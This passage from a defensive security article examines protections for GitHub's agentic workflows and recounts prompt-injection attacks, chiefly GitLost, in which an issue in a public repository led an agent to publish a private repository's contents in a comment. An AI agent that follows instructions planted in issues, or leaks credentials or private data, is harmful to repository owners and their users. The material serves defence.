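GitHub calls the actions an agent is allowed to request "safe outputs". According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can use them to create issues, comments and pull requests without giving the agent write permission. The maintainer can also limit how often the agent may request each action.

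Keeping credentials in a proxy outside the agent's container is a stronger defence against credential theft than removing secrets from one place at a time. Guan's attack on Copilot succeeded because Copilot's commands could read another process's credentials on the same machine. GitHub says that because the proxy holds the tokens, the agent never sees them and can't leak them. InfoQ (2026) describes an injected instruction that makes an agent look for credentials in local files or logs. An agent that follows such an instruction will find nothing if the credentials aren't in its container.

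The separation doesn't block a permitted action that is a bad idea. If an attacker deceives the agent into praising harmful code, the agent's comment is still valid, and the writing job posts it. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the scan as an additional layer of security. The scan also uses AI, so an attacker may be able to mislead both models, and GitHub's documentation doesn't give the scan's detection rate.

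By default, workflows using the `pull_request` trigger run only on pull requests from the same repository, according to a December 2025 version of GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices*. A maintainer can admit forks from certain owners, or use an asterisk to admit all of them. The default has the same drawback as an author filter, because outsiders get no automatic review.

### What maintainers write in their workflow files

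The protection depends on how each maintainer configures the workflow. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues studied how projects use the product in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026). They started with 4,533 generated workflow files in 1,528 repositories and kept the repositories with at least ten stars. After tracing the generated files to their plain-English sources and cleaning the data, they had 1,248 source files from 276 repositories.

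Each source file has a block of settings followed by instructions for the agent. The median file has 58 lines of settings and about 557 words of instructions, so reviewing one takes some effort. Of the files with at least 120 days of history, maintainers were still updating 78.2% in the fourth month, and each update could widen the agent's permissions.

Khelifi and colleagues sampled 294 files and labelled the types of instruction in them. Only 9.4% of the labelled workflows explicitly mentioned defending against prompt injection, and 25% contained any safety instruction. The other workflows may still have been protected, because the researchers didn't label settings or GitHub's built-in safeguards. A workflow with narrow permissions and no warning to the agent is probably safer than one with broad permissions and a long warning, since a model may not follow the warning.

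A workflow from the KubeStellar project shows how settings and instructions can get mixed up. The workflow labels an issue when someone assigns it to GitHub's Copilot agent. Its settings limit the agent to three labels, so a hijacked agent could do little through that route. But the settings also give the workflow direct permission to write to issues, which the separate labelling job should make unnecessary. The rule that the agent should act only on issues with a certain label is in the instructions, so it depends on the model obeying it, whereas a condition in the settings would work whatever the model did.

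Of the 365 projects that met the star requirement, 108 (29.6%) used a source file from another repository for at least one workflow. Sharing these files saves work, but one project's mistake can spread to others, as happened with GitHub's issue-summary template.

### GitLost

On 7 July 2026, Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. The product had been in public preview since 11 June, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma used. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a reply as a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

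In a public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request (Expert Insights, *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, 2026). The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read a private repository and published its contents in a public comment.

Separating reading from writing didn't prevent this because the agent never needed to write anything directly. It proposed a comment, which the maintainer had allowed it to do. A job that checks whether the agent may comment, and how often, can approve the request even though the text came from a private repository. The threat scan might also miss it. According to GitHub's documentation, the scan looks for injection attempts, secrets and malicious patches, but a page of private documentation needn't resemble any of these.

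Keeping credentials away from the agent doesn't help either. If a proxy adds a token to the agent's requests, the agent can misuse the token without seeing it, by reading whatever the token allows. A standard GITHUB_TOKEN covers only the repository where the workflow runs, so someone had presumably given this workflow a broader credential.

The workflow therefore had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, text from strangers and a way to publish. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had already demonstrated the same combination in May 2025, as Willison describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, with an agent that used GitHub's official MCP server and had access to its user's private repositories. They placed an issue in a public repository telling the agent to read the user's other repositories and add what it learned to a public file.

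Press reports differ on whether GitLost was a product flaw or a configuration mistake. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* calls it a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights blames a misconfigured workflow. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix it, and adds that GitHub had not yet documented the problem.

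The configuration was part of the cause, because an agent that answers issues in one public repository rarely needs to read every private one. But the product allowed a maintainer to combine that access with public comments, and the separate write permissions could easily make the combination seem safe. Noma's claim that code can't fix the problem is true only in the sense that no patch can guarantee a model will ignore a stranger's instructions. Software can still restrict which repositories the agent may read.

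The attack was also harder than some reports suggest. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) says an unauthenticated attacker needed only to post one issue, but posting an issue requires a GitHub account, though not one belonging to the organisation. Outsiders also can't normally assign issues, so an employee or an automated rule would have had to assign this one before the agent started.

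### Limiting what the agent can read

The most dependable protection against an attack like GitLost is a token that can't read the private repositories. GitHub Agentic Workflows also has a filter that can reduce the access the token gives but can't extend it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the filter's two main settings. One lists the repositories the agent may read, and the other sets how trustworthy an item, such as an issue, must be before the agent sees it. The filter applies to both GitHub's MCP server and its command-line tool.

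In Noma's workflow, limiting the agent to the public repository would have prevented it from reading the private contents, provided the filter worked as intended. This restriction has little effect on an agent that handles issues in one project, but it hinders an agent that has to compare code across several repositories.

The trust setting has a more awkward drawback. In GitHub Next's example, the agent sorts new issues but sees only approved content, and its instructions mention issues "from trusted contributors". An agent with this setting can't sort a stranger's bug report because it never sees it. The author filter has the same trade-off, but the trust setting also protects an agent that reads several items in one run. If the agent starts on a colleague's issue and then looks up similar reports, the trust setting hides the untrusted ones.

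A project that wants its agent to help outsiders has to let the agent read their text. It can still deny that agent access to private repositories and run tasks that need private data in a separate workflow that outsiders can't influence.

### Publishing credentials and caches

Other defences limit the damage after an attacker has taken over an agent or a job. The most harmful result is usually an unauthorised release, so it matters how a project authenticates to the package registry when it publishes.

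Cline adopted trusted publishing after its unauthorised release. Maintainers specify in the registry which workflow may publish a package, and that workflow gets a short-lived credential each time it runs. A triage agent then has no stored token to find, and if maintainers have deleted all the old tokens, they can't forget to revoke one. In a progress report on its security changes, GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from CI the most important step a project can take against these attacks.

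Trusted publishing works only if both the registry and the CI system support it. npm added support for CircleCI, another CI service, in April 2026. Trusted publishing also doesn't protect a release job that runs an attacker's code, as the TanStack attack showed.

npm's staged publishing, available since May 2026, adds a check after the release job. A new version waits in a staging area until someone approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from their phone. If Cline had required this for its npm package, the stolen token alone would not have been enough to release version 2.3.0. The cost is that a person has to approve every release, including any nightly version that a project used to publish while its maintainers slept. The approver also has to notice if something is wrong, which would be hard with a package like TanStack's that came from the correct workflow and had valid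 attestations.

npm is also changing what happens when someone installs a package. Version 12, which GitHub announced in June 2026, turns off install scripts unless the user has approved them. The unauthorised Cline release relied on such a script to install OpenClaw. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, so their users will have to approve them individually. The change gives less protection against a hijacked agent with a general shell, which could run the attacker's code in another way.

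Waiting before updating can help protect projects that depend on other people's packages. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates. The malicious versions of Nx and Cline were available for about four and eight hours respectively, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. The delay doesn't protect people who install the newest version themselves, and it also holds back ordinary bug fixes.

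Isolating caches makes jobs somewhat slower. Under GitHub's June 2026 restriction, a triage job can no longer save its downloads to the default branch's cache for later runs. A release job that doesn't use the cache is slower too, but it is also protected from the scheduled and manually started workflows that the restriction doesn't cover.

### GitHub's plans for secrets and outgoing traffic

GitHub's March 2026 security roadmap for Actions includes two proposals that would change what an attacker can gain from a hijacked runner (GitHub, 2026). Scoped secrets would control which workflows receive a credential, and an outbound firewall would control where a runner can send data.

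At the time of the roadmap, maintainers stored secrets for a whole repository or organisation. Scoped secrets would let them tie a credential to a particular branch, environment or workflow file, so a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive it. GitHub also plans to stop letting everyone with write access to a repository manage its secrets.

Scoping secrets more narrowly would have reduced the number of ways to reach the aqua-bot token, which Aqua used in at least 33 workflows. But scoping can't protect a secret from a workflow that is supposed to have it. If the agent's workflow needs a key for its model, that workflow still receives the key, and the maintainer has to rely on a proxy or a separate container to keep it from the agent.

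GitHub's own runners can contact any server by default, so an attacker can easily send stolen data out. GitHub's planned firewall would let an organisation block every destination that isn't on a permitted list, and limit the types of web request. It would run outside the virtual machine, where an attacker couldn't turn it off even with full control of the runner. To write the list, the organisation would first record which sites its workflows contact. Maintaining the list would take work, and a build would fail if it needed a new site that nobody had added.

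GitHub aimed to release a public preview of scoped secrets by late September 2026 and of the firewall by late December. Its progress report, whose latest items date from July, doesn't list scoped secrets among the completed changes. The report describes the firewall as a technical preview that records outgoing traffic but can't yet block it. This version could help an organisation find out where a stolen credential was sent, but it couldn't stop the theft.

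Projects that need to block traffic sooner have other options. GitHub (2024) already let customers place its runners inside their own Azure network and apply that network's outbound rules. *Now available* (Batista, 2025) announces outbound filtering for the runners Depot sells, and Namespace's *Changelog #21* announces a similar feature for Namespace runners. These options require a paid service or some network administration, so small volunteer projects may be unable to use them.

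Even a firewall that blocks traffic wouldn't have stopped GitLost, which needed only GitHub. An attacker can also misuse another site the firewall permits, as Meged did with Hugging Face's download counts.

GitHub has finished another part of the roadmap, and since June 2026 organisations have been able to set rules for who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. An organisation could, for example, ban `pull_request_target` in all its repositories, or apply an author filter without editing each workflow file. The roadmap also describes a trial mode that lists the runs a new rule would have blocked, so an organisation can see what the rule would disrupt before enforcing it.

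### Which mechanism each defence addresses

| Defence | Mechanism it addresses | What it doesn't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout doesn't save its token | The agent's commands can read a token in git's settings | Theft of other credentials; misleading reviews | Later steps that push code must log in separately |
| Restricted tools | An outsider's text can make the agent run any command | Misleading reviews; flaws in how the harness enforces the limits | Tasks that need a shell |
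| Removing Markdown files from the checkout | The harness treats a fork's files as the owners' guidance | Instructions in descriptions or other file formats | The agent can't read documentation or the project's own instructions |
| Author filter | An outsider can start the agent | Harmful files already merged; stolen trusted accounts | Outsiders get no automatic service |
| Approval of each run | The agent starts before anyone has looked at the contribution | Attacks the maintainer doesn't notice | Maintainers' time and slower reviews |
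| Advisory-only permissions | The agent can merge code by itself | Leaked credentials; misleading reviews | A person has to decide on every merge |
| Separate job for writing | The agent that reads strangers' text can also change the repository | Harm through permitted actions, such as GitLost | More settings to maintain and a fixed list of actions |
| Limits on what the agent can read | The agent can read private data that its task doesn't need | Leaks from the repositories it may read | Less context; strict trust settings exclude strangers' issues |
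| Passing the model's answer as data | The shell runs part of the answer as a command | False or misleading text | Almost none |
| Separate caches | A job with few permissions can leave files for a release job | Other ways of running code in the release job | Slower builds |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | A stolen token keeps working until someone revokes it | Theft during the release job itself | Setup, and support from the registry and CI system |
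| Staged publishing | A credential alone is enough to publish | Harmful releases that the approver doesn't recognise | A person has to approve every release |
| Scoped secrets (planned) | Workflows can receive secrets they don't need | Theft from a workflow that does need the secret | Setting rules for each secret |
| Outbound firewall (logging only in the technical preview) | A runner can send data to any server | Leaks through GitHub and other permitted sites | Maintaining a list of permitted sites |
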